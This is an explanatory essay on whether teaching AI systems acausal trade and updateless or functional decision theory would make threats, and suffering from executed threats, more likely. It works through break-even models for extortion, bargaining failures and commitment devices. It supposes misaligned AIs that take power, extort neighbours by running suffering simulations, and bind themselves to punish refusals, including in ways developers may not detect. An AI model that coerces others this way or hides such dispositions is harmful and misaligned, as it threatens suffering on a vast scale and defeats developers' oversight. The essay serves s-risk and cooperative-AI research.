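# Could teaching AI systems to bargain and trade acausally make threats, and suffering from threats, more likely?

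## Background: extreme suffering, threats, and trade between agents that never meet

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Most AI safety research aims to prevent misalignment or to keep a misaligned system under human control. A smaller body of research examines what developers could still influence if both efforts fail and nobody agrees to halt AI development. Some misaligned AIs could be worse than others. Some might bargain with other powerful agents where others would fight, and some might rely on threats. Whether they rely on threats could matter a great deal, because carrying out threats is one proposed way that AIs or other agents could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

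### Fallback dispositions for a misaligned AI

Lukas Finnveden set out the proposal in *Project Ideas* (2024), a series published by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks which dispositions we would prefer in a misaligned AI that takes power, meaning lasting tendencies to act or reason in certain ways, including in situations the developers never tested. Some of these dispositions concern how the AI deals with actors of comparable power. These could be humans who still have a chance against it, other misaligned AIs on Earth, aliens it might meet, or civilizations so distant that no signal will ever pass between them and us. An interaction counts as better if it leaves those other actors better off by their own standards, ideally without the AI giving up much.

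The first of the four entries on Finnveden's list is the AI's decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects, while evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it indicates about the world, including how similar agents choose. An EDT agent might cooperate more because of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). This is the proposal to benefit the values of distant agents who reason similarly, since doing so is evidence that they do the same. Finnveden would also like the AI to lack spite, a desire to frustrate what others want, and notes that human sadism shows such desires can arise naturally.

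The next item is a preference for diminishing returns to resources over linear or increasing ones. Suppose two AIs contest a region of space. An AI that values resources linearly is indifferent between half the region for certain and an even chance of the whole. If its value instead grows with the square root of what it holds, the certain half is worth about 0.71 of the whole and the gamble 0.5, so it has a reason to settle. Forethought adds that strong enough diminishing returns might also weaken an AI's motive to overthrow humans, provided that humans have credibly promised to treat digital minds well.

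The last entry is "porous values", which Finnveden lists without argument. The term comes from Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), a paper on fallback methods for when the best ways of giving an AI good values prove too hard. Roughly, a porous AI cares about things that others can supply from anywhere with very few resources, so a distant agent could gain its cooperation with little effort. The essay *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* points out that if an agent cares only about its own surroundings, faraway agents can do little to frustrate its values, but they also have nothing to offer it. An AI that is open to distant trade may therefore also be exposed to distant harm, which is already a reason to be suspicious of the package.

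One reason to care how a hostile AI treats alien civilizations is that some of them may hold values that overlap with ours, and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) may give us reasons to care about the values of others too. A more selfish reason is that Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that trade with distant civilizations would lead an AI to leave us a small utopia. Sparing humanity would take very little of the AI's resources, since our solar system is a negligible fraction of what it could reach.

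It is uncertain whether developers could instill any of this. Fine-tuning, the obvious method, shapes behavior in situations that developers can stage, but the behavior that matters would occur in strange situations after they have lost control. Even if corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) is an unnatural property that is hard to train, an absence of spite need not be as hard. Finnveden guesses that an absence of spite could plausibly be common under some training schemes, but regards all of these schemes as much worse than successful alignment. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden calls the attempt to improve misaligned AIs for the sake of cooperation with distant ones "very gnarly" and finds it hard to tell which changes would help or hurt on net.

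### Suffering as a bargaining tactic

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, sets the threshold at intense suffering vastly greater than all that has existed on Earth so far. That history includes the animals people kill for meat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* estimates that by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for this purpose. The usual s-risk scenarios involve space settlement and enormous populations of digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all.

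The Center, a research group that concentrates on these risks, sorts them by cause. Suffering can be a side effect of something an agent wants, as it mostly was under slavery. It can occur in nature without any agent's involvement, as it does among wild animals. Or an agent can cause it on purpose. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, counts threats as an important form of this deliberate harm. Unlike cruelty, threats can lead to suffering that no agent wants for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that when AIs with different goals fail to reach a compromise, they may create such suffering as a tactic, leaving every party worse off than a deal would have.

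A slaveholder wants labor, so how much the slaves suffer depends on what the labor requires. A threatener, by contrast, chooses a harm because the target wants to avoid it. If the target cares only about how many crystals of a certain kind exist, the natural threat is to smash crystals, which need not make anyone suffer. If the target cares about suffering, the threatener has reason to threaten suffering, in whatever amount seems likely to sway the target. Compassion in an AI or a distant civilization could therefore make suffering useful as a threat.

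The Center concedes that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. Nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have better uses for their resources than increasing suffering. This second point is a good reason to doubt that sadistic AIs will cause suffering on a vast scale. It gives less reason to doubt that AIs will make threats, since a threat requires only an agent that wants something else and thinks the threat will get it.

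### Threats, offers and baselines

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his account, a threatener says that if the other party acts a certain way, it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that I will call the police is a warning, because I would want to call them anyway, while saying that I will shoot is a threat, because I would rather not. A threat therefore needs some form of commitment, since otherwise the target can expect the threatener to back down.

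Schelling also points out that a threat, unlike a promise, requires its maker to give something up when it fails rather than when it succeeds. If every threat worked, nobody would suffer the threatened harm, so the danger lies mostly in executed threats, which the threatener carries out after the target refuses. In what follows, a threat is a declared or understood policy of harming another agent, at some loss to oneself, unless that agent meets a demand.

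Philosophers have argued over the line between a threat and an offer of trade since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. On Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* presents it, P coerces Q out of doing A when two things happen. First, P, aiming to stop Q from doing A, tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive than refraining. Second, Q finds this credible and refrains, partly to make the consequence less likely. Two parts of this account fit the present subject badly. Q has to refrain, so the account excludes threats that Q defies and P carries out. P also has to communicate with Q, which agents who never meet cannot do. Nozick's way of separating threats from offers still applies.

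Both have the form "I will bring about C if and only if you do A". A robber can say "your money or your life", and so can a company with the only drug for a fatal illness. What separates them is a baseline, the course of events that would have followed without the proposal. Write *n* for how good that course is for the recipient, *a* for how good it is to comply, and *b* for how good it is to refuse. *Coercive Offers* reports a test that Steiner proposed in 1975:

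- offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- "throffer", a mixture of the two: *a* > *n* > *b*

The robber's victim would have kept both money and health (*n*), loses the money by complying (*a*) and gets hurt by refusing (*b*). The patient who turns down the drug is as ill as before, so *b* equals *n*. *Coercive Offers* objects that the test fails for bad offers, which the recipient would rather refuse, so *b* is greater than *a*. The objection is right, but it doesn't affect the useful part of the test, which is that a threat, unlike an ordinary offer, makes refusal worse than the baseline.

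Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline *n*, and people can disagree about *n*. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. Compared with what usually happens, a slave who refuses is no worse off, so the proposal is an offer. But if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other, it contains no beating, and the proposal is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, asks instead whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Harry Frankfurt doubted that the normal course of events could serve as a baseline at all. In his example, which the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) retells, a merchant who raises prices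 makes customers worse off than before but is still making an offer, only a less attractive one.

The same dispute could arise between AIs. An AI might run vast simulations containing minds that suffer, and offer to stop if a compassionate neighbor pays. This is a trade the neighbor may welcome if the AI runs the simulations for its own research, but it is extortion if the AI started them because the neighbor would pay. The two cases can look identical from outside, and an AI that knows its neighbors pay for relief has a reason to take up the research. An AI taught to "trade freely and never give in to threats" can follow that rule only if it can work out what the other party would have done without the prospect of payment. Agents that never meet have no shared history or law to settle the matter.

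### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose two AIs run almost the same program. Each chooses, in a separate room, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the other room. If the near-copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating yields 3*q* on average and defecting yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. Defecting is better whatever *q* is, so two CDT agents both defect and get 1 each.

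An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other agent's choice. If the two choose alike with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, about 71%. Against a near-copy that matches it 99% of the time, the EDT agent expects 2.97 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting, so it cooperates.

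Defenders of CDT reply that an agent's choice does not affect what the other program does, so an agent who cooperates to get good news about that program gives up a point or two. Defenders of EDT answer that their agents get 3 points and CDT agents get 1. Philosophers have not settled whether an agent should care about what its choice causes or what it reveals. EDT does not make an agent kind, since the same EDT agent defects against a stranger whose choice matches its own only half the time.

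Updatelessness means following the policy that would have looked best before you learned your present situation, even if doing so now leaves you worse off. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* discusses people who pool risks, and the following example is a version of that case. Alice and Bob have 100 coins each, and a coin toss will decide which of them loses everything. Both would rather have 50 coins for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they agree to share whatever is left. Alice wins the toss. She now gains nothing by handing over 50 coins, so if nobody can enforce the deal and her choice is not evidence about anyone else's, she would keep them under both CDT and EDT. An updateless Alice pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss. If Bob can predict her well, Alice gets the insurance only if she is updateless.

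Carrying out a threat after the target has refused has the same structure. The threatener loses something by doing it now, but is following a policy that may have looked worthwhile earlier.

### Trade without contact

In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate benefit each other, each acting on its prediction of the other or on a correlation between their choices. Finnveden gives an example with two factions, A and B. On one planet, a supporter of A can either fight B for influence or work on something both factions value, such as preventing a disaster. On a planet far out of reach, a supporter of B faces the same choice with the factions reversed and thinks about it in a similar way.

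In an invented example, fighting gains 10 for a supporter's own faction and takes 10 from the other, the common project is worth 6 to each faction, and both supporters care about what happens on either planet. If both fight, each faction ends with 0. If both choose the common project, each ends with 12. If only one chooses it, that supporter's faction ends with −4 and the other with 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma again. By the same arithmetic as before, an EDT agent chooses the common project if the chance that the two choose alike is above 62.5%, even though they never communicate.

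The example depends on whose decisions are correlated. If A's supporter gives up the fight, that is evidence that B's supporters will too, but also that A's supporters on other planets will. With these numbers, faction A loses 4 for each additional A supporter who gives up and gains 16 for each B supporter who does. So for Finnveden, the strength of the argument depends on the ratio between the two kinds of evidence.

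An agent that can model a distant mind well enough to offer it conditional help may also be able to make conditional threats against it. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* tentatively favors making AIs more acausally cooperative, whether or not humans stay in control of them. But it prefers improving their competence at acausal reasoning to pushing them toward particular views, since nobody knows the full consequences of any decision theory.

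The question is whether dispositions toward bargaining and acausal trade would raise or lower the suffering to expect from executed threats. That suffering is roughly the product of the number of threats made, the share that targets refuse, the share of refused threats that the threatener carries out, and the suffering each executed threat causes. An AI's dispositions can affect how often it makes threats and whether it carries them out. They can also affect how exposed it is to threats from others and whether it gives in. These effects can offset each other. For example, an AI that reliably refuses may attract fewer threats, but it will refuse those it does receive.

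## When making a threat pays, and why some threats are carried out

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes a threat as a two-player game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener accepts resistance or punishes it. Like Schelling, Ellsberg thinks the threatener has to make punishment believable, and he lists several ways to do so, such as committing to it irrevocably. Suppose for now that the threatener has managed this and will certainly punish resistance. It still has to decide whether the threat is worth making.

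### The break-even point

Here is a small model, invented for illustration. A threatener gains *G* if the target concedes. If the target refuses, the threatener gains nothing and pays *c* to carry out the threat. It expects the target to concede with probability *p*. On average the threat brings in *pG* and costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so it pays when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*G* + *c*).

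If *G* is 10 and *c* is 1, the break-even point is 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows what happens over 100 opportunities to make such a threat.

| Chance of concession | Average gain per threat | Threats made | Threats executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 90 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 |

A target that concedes to 20% of threats still makes threatening profitable, and it suffers eight times as many executed threats as a target that concedes to 90%. Partial resistance can therefore be worse than either extreme, and the worst position is a concession rate just above the threatener's break-even point. Training an AI to resist threats somewhat more often could increase the harm unless its concession rate falls below that point.

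The table doesn't justify giving in, because it assumes that both targets face the same number of opportunities. A threat against the more compliant target is worth about seven times as much to the threatener, so more agents would look for ways to threaten it. If it attracted over eight times as many threats, more would be carried out against it than against the resister, and it would also hand over an average of 9 units per threat. Baumann adds that resources gained through extortion can make a malicious agent more powerful.

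The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *G*, and for advanced AIs this ratio could be tiny. For example, an AI might demand a share of a star system and carry out its threat by running a computation. If *c* is a thousandth of *G*, threats are worth making against any target that concedes more than about 0.1% of the time, so a target has to refuse almost every time to deter them. Retaliation raises the threshold by adding to *c*, the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat. If *c* is as large as *G*, the threshold is 50%.

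Because *p* is the threatener's estimate, a policy of never conceding protects a target only if threateners can detect it. If the target looks just like others, 20% of whom concede, it receives the same threats as they do, refuses them all, and suffers whenever one is carried out.

A credible threat does not have to hurt the target more than the threatener, contrary to a common claim that Slantchev (2014) rejects in *National Security Strategy*. The target has to compare the harm with the demand. If it believes the threat, it has reason to give up 10 to avoid losing 12, even if the threatener would lose 30 by carrying the threat out. That large loss does raise how likely the target must be to give in for the threatener to break even, to 75% if the concession is worth 10 to the threatener.

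### Four factors behind the harm

Recall that the expected suffering from threats is roughly

threats made × share refused × share of refused threats executed × suffering per execution.

The number of threats made depends on how many agents can make them and expect to profit. Diminishing returns to resources, one of the dispositions Finnveden would like a misaligned AI to have, deter threats that take many resources to execute much more than threats that take few, and those that take few seem more worrying. Suppose the threatener starts with 10 units and values its holdings by their square root. With the earlier numbers, where executing the threat uses 1 unit, the break-even point rises only from 9% to 11%. If executing it uses 9 units, the break-even point rises from 47% to 62%.

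How well an agent understands others also affects this factor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, treats the ability to model other minds as dual-use, along with the abilities to make commitments and to punish. Each can support cooperation but can also be used to manipulate or coerce.

Targets refuse a larger share of threats when their policies are firmer or when the threatener demands more.

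Whether the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal depends on its decision theory and on how it can bind itself. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), cannot bind itself and has no reputation to protect would rather not carry it out. But an agent that reliably backs down will get few concessions, so the third factor affects the first two.

Another invented example shows how strong this interaction can be. A threatener makes a demand that would leave the target worse off by 10 if it conceded. The loss from the threatened harm differs between targets and is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A target concedes if its loss times the chance that the threat is carried out is above 10.

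- If the chance of execution is 5%, nobody concedes, so there is no point in making the threat.
- If it is 20%, targets who would lose more than 50 concede and the other half refuse. Out of 100 threats, the threatener executes 10, at an average loss of 25 to the target. The total loss is 250.
- If execution is certain, only targets who would lose less than 10 refuse. The threatener again executes 10 threats out of 100, but the average loss is now 5 and the total is 50.

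The harm is greatest when threats are only somewhat credible. Raising an AI's credibility from 5% to 20% makes things worse, while raising it from 20% to certainty makes them better. The exact figures depend on the even spread of losses, but the example illustrates a warning in Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligences (AGIs), *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Perfect credibility might remove some causes of conflict, but a partial improvement could lead agents to threaten more often and raise total losses. Clifton cites internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk in support.

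The suffering per executed threat was fixed in that example, but a threatener can often choose it. To extract 10 from a target that expects the threat to be carried out one time in twenty, it must threaten a harm worth more than 200 to the target. If execution is certain, any harm above 10 is enough. An agent whose targets doubt its threats therefore has a reason to threaten greater harm. A disposition that halves the chance of execution might lead the agent to double the threatened harm, leaving the expected suffering per refusal unchanged. Larger harms usually take more resources to inflict, though, which puts some limit on this increase.

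### Would intelligent agents always settle?

One objection to worrying about threats is that carrying one out leaves both sides worse off than a deal would have, so two sufficiently intelligent agents should find the deal. Political scientists study the same puzzle when they ask why rational states go to war.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the puzzle precise. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, the first state wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both are risk-neutral, they prefer settling to fighting whenever the settlement gives the first state between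 *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Risk aversion tends to widen this range.

Fearon asks what stops the two sides in a war from agreeing beforehand on something they both prefer, since a war that might be worth its expected losses still needs that explanation. The same question applies to threats. If carrying out a threat would leave the target worse off by 50 and the threatener by 1, any payment between 0 and 50 from the target would be better for both.

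But a deal that is better for both sides than carrying out the threat can still leave the target worse off than if it had never been threatened. If an agent settles with everyone who threatens it, threats against it are as profitable as they can be. Intelligence therefore doesn't by itself favor settling, because an intelligent target might refuse a deal that would be worthwhile in isolation in order to discourage later threats.

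Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone than some other available outcome. Clifton argues that, aside from a few implausible edge cases, agents who maximize expected utility reach such an outcome only because of private information, an inability to commit to peace, or a failure to coordinate. These possible causes are the same whatever decision theory the agents use, though some theories, such as evidential decision theory (EDT), may lead to conflict less often.

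**Private information.** A threatener that knows exactly what the target will do has no reason to make a threat the target will refuse, but one that has to guess may make such a threat by mistake. In lecture notes on crises between states, Slantchev (2014) finds that war cannot occur in the equilibria of a simple escalation game when both sides have complete information.

Suppose half of all targets would pay up to 4 to avoid a certain harm and the other half would pay up to 12. Carrying out a threat costs the threatener 1. If it demands 4, everyone pays and it gets 4 per target. If it demands 12, half of them pay and it carries out the threat against the rest, for an average gain of 5.5 per target. A rational threatener that can't tell the targets apart will therefore demand 12, knowing in advance that it will carry out half of its threats.

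Telling the threatener the truth may not help a target who can pay only 4, because a target who would pay 12 has an incentive to say the same thing. Fearon makes the same point about war. If each state is sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds, so the states must be keeping something from each other. They may do so because bluffing can get them a better deal.

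AIs may have better ways of proving what they know. Clifton suggests they could copy themselves and have the copies inspect each other, reporting back only what is needed for a deal. This would also help an agent that can't safely reveal everything, for example because its opponent would learn about a weakness. It might not work between very complex civilizations, because the only way to find out how willing one of them is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it, and it may be hard to verify that the information it discloses is real.

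**Inability to commit to peace.** In Clifton's example, two countries might agree to settle a dispute over an indivisible holy site by lottery, but the loser has no reason to honor the result unless something binds it. Extortion has a similar problem. A target would pay 10 once to avoid a harm of 50, but if it expects the threatener to demand the same amount five more times, the total is 60, so it refuses the first demand. Both sides would prefer a single payment and a binding promise never to return. If the threatener cannot make that promise, it may carry out a threat that a contract would have prevented.

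In this case, the ability to commit reduces harm, but it also lets an agent bind itself to punish. This makes things difficult for AI developers, because a system that can prove it will honor a treaty can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

**Agents may not know how the other side will bargain**, even if they know each other's strength and values. The earlier threatener expects to gain from a threat if the chance of concession is above 9%. Its target can concede and lose 10, or refuse and risk losing 50, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance of execution is below 20%. If the threatener puts the chance of concession at 50% and the target puts the chance of execution at 10%, then given those beliefs it is sensible for the threatener to make the threat and for the target to refuse. If the threatener has already bound itself to execute the threat, it then has to do so.

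DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that even advanced AIs may fail to agree on what split is fair, and gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing what the other has done. Clifton notes that conditional commitments could soften such clashes, for instance by triggering another round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. But agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

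**Conflict-seeking preferences.** It's also possible that one of the agents loses nothing from conflict. Clifton's examples are an agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement, and a purely spiteful agent. Clifton considers both extremes quite unlikely. Milder versions would still worsen the other three problems by narrowing the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting. A taste for risk, the opposite of diminishing returns, has this effect. In the threat model, any satisfaction an agent gets from the harm itself reduces what it loses by carrying out a threat.

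The objection's remaining strength depends on when the agents meet. It seems quite strong if they can inspect each other thoroughly and sign binding treaties before anyone has made a threat, and they might then rarely carry out threats against each other. It is much weaker for the first powerful AIs. Clifton points out that AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine their opponents or design more transparent successors. Even if they could build such successors, they might be reluctant to take the time while rivals are gaining strength.

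Clifton also admits that the definition is too broad, since it counts a small waste of resources as well as a catastrophe. Agents could fail to reach the best deal and still avoid the worst outcomes, so we can't use the causes of conflict to estimate how much suffering to expect. But we shouldn't assume that losses will shrink as agents become more capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, says that better communication and reasoning should reduce coordination failures among agents with the same goal, but that greater capabilities may lead to worse outcomes when agents' goals differ.

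### Suffering or destroyed resources

A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda saw conflict and executed threats as the most plausible routes to s-risks, since an amoral AI would otherwise have no particular reason to make humans suffer. Another commenter replied that an intergalactic civilization could cause more suffering than exists on Earth by using 0.01% of its resources for nature simulations or realistic games with minds that suffer. The first commenter then limited the claim to the largest s-risks, in which agents optimize for suffering. The Center thinks that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, but doesn't give a figure. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) lists threats to bring about worst-case outcomes as one possibility, but warns that all the listed scenarios together might make up only a small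 fraction of s-risks.

Whether a threatener threatens to cause suffering depends on how much harm, by the target's standards, it can do with a given amount of resources. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business. She chooses this over threatening to burn $100, which would cost her the same, because Bob ordinarily has no reason to care if she burns her own money.

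Suppose an AI can use one unit of computing power either to disable machinery that its target values at 20 or to run minds whose suffering the target would give up 50 to prevent. The AI will tend to threaten to cause the suffering.

Threatening to cause suffering also has two practical advantages over threatening to destroy a target's resources. To destroy resources, the threatener has to reach them, and they may be far away or well defended. It can create suffering on its own computers, which works as a threat if the target cares about suffering wherever it occurs. The threatener also can't destroy more than the target owns, but it can threaten more suffering as its own resources grow, and this strengthens the threat as long as the target cares about the additional suffering.

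In some cases, a threatener would still prefer to destroy resources rather than cause suffering, even when its target is compassionate. Destroying a rival's weapons or factories may be useful in itself, which offsets some of what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The threatener may itself care somewhat about suffering. Or other powerful agents nearby may be willing to retaliate against anyone who creates suffering on a large scale, but not to join a fight over property. Even an AI entirely indifferent to suffering would have to count that retaliation as part of *c*.

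## How acausal reasoning changes making, executing and refusing threats

The break-even calculation assumed that the threatener was certain to punish refusal. But once the target has refused, punishing it gains the threatener nothing, which Ellsberg saw as a built-in weakness of threats. Whether an AI would punish anyway depends on how it makes decisions. Some forms of acausal reasoning remove this weakness, but they can also make a target better at refusing.

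### After the refusal

Suppose again that the threatener gains 10 if the target concedes and loses 1 by carrying out the threat. Once the target has refused, a CDT agent with no reputation to protect and no way to bind itself won't carry out the threat, because doing so yields −1 and not doing so yields 0. Its threat is therefore not credible to anyone who understands this.

An updateless agent instead ranks whole policies by how good they looked before it knew the target's answer. Suppose targets can predict what it will do, and half of them would concede to a threat they expect it to carry out. It can choose among these policies:

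- Make no threats, which yields 0.
- Threaten, but back down after a refusal. Every target foresees this and refuses, so this also yields 0.
- Threaten, and punish refusal. This yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average.

The updateless agent therefore punishes refusal, even after learning that this target refuses and that punishment can only lower its own payoff by 1. Alice did much the same when she handed over 50 coins after winning the toss. Over 100 such encounters, the updateless agent carries out 50 threats and the CDT agent carries out none. This is the main reason to fear that teaching AIs to reason acausally would lead to more executed threats.

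The difference is easy to see in the equations of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside other agents' predictions of it. FDT belongs to a family that its defenders call logical decision theories. Write *a* for an act, *x* for what the agent has observed and *V* for how good the outcome is. The two kinds of agent choose the *a* that maximizes

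- CDT: E[*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*]
- FDT: E[*V* | do(output on *x* = *a*)]

Here "do" means setting one variable directly and recomputing only what depends on it. Let *x* be the target's refusal. The CDT agent takes the refusal as given and compares −1 with 0. The FDT agent considers the average outcome if its procedure outputs "punish" whenever it observes a refusal. That average includes the targets who predicted this output and conceded, so the FDT agent compares 4.5 with 0.

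To use the FDT formula, an agent needs a map of everything that depends on its procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to build such a map in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent with a bad map might punish targets who never predicted its behavior.

EDT agents are harder to classify. In an isolated case, an EDT agent drops the threat, because it has already seen the refusal and punishing would leave it with fewer resources. But if it also cares about what similar agents with the same goals achieve elsewhere, punishing would be evidence that those agents punish too, and that their targets, expecting this, often concede. The agent could then think the loss of 1 worthwhile, even without being updateless.

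A policy of punishing refusal only benefits the threatener if it changes what targets do. Suppose 20% of targets would concede to a bluff because they can't rule out that it is serious. Bluffing then brings in 2 on average, and punishing refusal does better only if it raises the concession rate above about 27%. If targets can't tell a bluffer from a punisher, and an updateless agent knows this, it will bluff, just as a CDT agent might. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that others would readily believe an AI is updateless, since ordinary updating works well in the vast majority of situations and seems the natural default. That is somewhat reassuring. It would be worse if an AI overestimated how well others can read it, and so punished refusals that its policy could never have prevented.

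### Would a CDT agent punish anyway?

The main reply to this worry is that advanced AIs may be able to commit themselves to carrying out threats whatever their decision theory. Before it makes the threat, a CDT agent can see that it would gain 4.5 on average if targets knew it was certain to punish refusal. It might build a successor system that automatically punishes refusal and that it cannot recall. If building this system and proving its existence to the target would reduce the agent's payoff by less than 4.5, the agent has an ordinary causal reason to do it.

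DiGiovanni makes the same point about cooperation. Two CDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma can each submit a program that cooperates if the other's program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither agent needs an acausal decision theory, because the programs read each other and respond by ordinary cause and effect. A program that reads the target's answer and punishes refusal would be no harder to write.

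If an AI can easily bind itself and others can easily verify that it has, acausal reasoning adds little to the danger. But an AI can't always bind itself in time. Suppose the target studied the AI's code last week and has already decided how to respond. Binding itself today can't change what the target concluded, so a CDT agent has no reason to do it. An updateless agent still follows the policy that would have been best for the agent if the target had found it in the code.

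A commenter on the essay objected that CDT agents would foresee such cases and commit in advance to a broad rule, and so behave like agents that follow a logical decision theory. DiGiovanni answered that a CDT agent gains from a commitment only where the commitment affects what others believe or do, so the agent has no reason to extend the rule to cases where nobody could have observed the commitment. This seems right, and it means the two kinds of agent differ most where contact is limited.

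Developers could look for an irrevocable punishing device and forbid it, but they might see no sign of an updateless disposition until a target refuses a threat.

The effect of the teaching also depends on what AIs would be like without it. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on a common type of reinforcement learning. Under some assumptions, this type of learning can only settle on the choice a CDT agent would make in Newcomb's problem, the standard case for separating CDT from its rivals. If this holds for advanced AIs, training would not make them updateless by accident, and deliberately making them updateless would make a real difference to any that couldn't bind themselves.

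### The target who never gives in

A target that looks only at the consequences of its present options is easy to exploit. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in themselves when that looks better.

Yudkowsky and other defenders of logical decision theories think a wiser agent would escape this. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with a case of mechanical blackmail, in which a blackmailer has written a program that, if run, will publish information costing her and her target $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the target can stop it. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees payment. CDT and EDT agents who receive the blackmail letter pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing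 $1,000,000. An FDT agent would refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and doesn't run the program, so the FDT agent loses nothing.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) calls FDT's recommendations in cases like this "insane". Someone who already has the letter can no longer avoid receiving it, and must choose between a small loss and ruin. Defenders answer that if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, anyone who would refuse never receives the letter.

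That answer holds only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately. Suppose she misjudges people with probability *e* and runs the program whenever she predicts payment. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 with probability *e*, and a payer loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *e*. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With an error rate of 1%, the refuser loses $10,000 on average and the payer $990, so an FDT agent would pay too. An FDT agent refuses only when refusal deters well enough, which is different from never giving in.

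A blackmailer who errs 1% of the time also takes a large risk, since she loses $1,000,000 whenever she picks a refuser by mistake. Blackmail is worthwhile for her only if more than about 91% of her potential targets would pay. A refuser is therefore much safer among other refusers than among payers. AIs might lose far less by carrying out threats against each other, though, and a threatener that loses almost nothing when a threat fails has little reason to find out who refuses before threatening them.

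A target can sometimes give in without making threats profitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) explains a rule from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows the rule and thinks $5 is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is slightly less than the $5 it would get by offering an even split.

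Samin applies the same rule to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. The fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time, so the two would crash only 3% of the time. The aggressor would then average 1.85, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

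The rule looks this good because a crash is terrible for the aggressor. In general, it lets the target give in slightly less often than the threatener needs to break even. For threats with very little downside for the threatener, that break-even rate is close to zero, so the rule is practically the same as never giving in. A target following it will then suffer the harm almost every time it faces a threatener it hasn't deterred.

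### Threateners who have already decided

All of this assumes that the threatener chooses its policy in response to the target's. DiGiovanni questions whether the target should count on this. The target has made its policy independent of the threatener's so that nobody can exploit it, and the threatener may have reasoned the same way. The threatener may have committed to carrying out its threats before it knew anything about this target, because it expected most targets to give in. If it then meets a target that never gives in, it carries out the threat.

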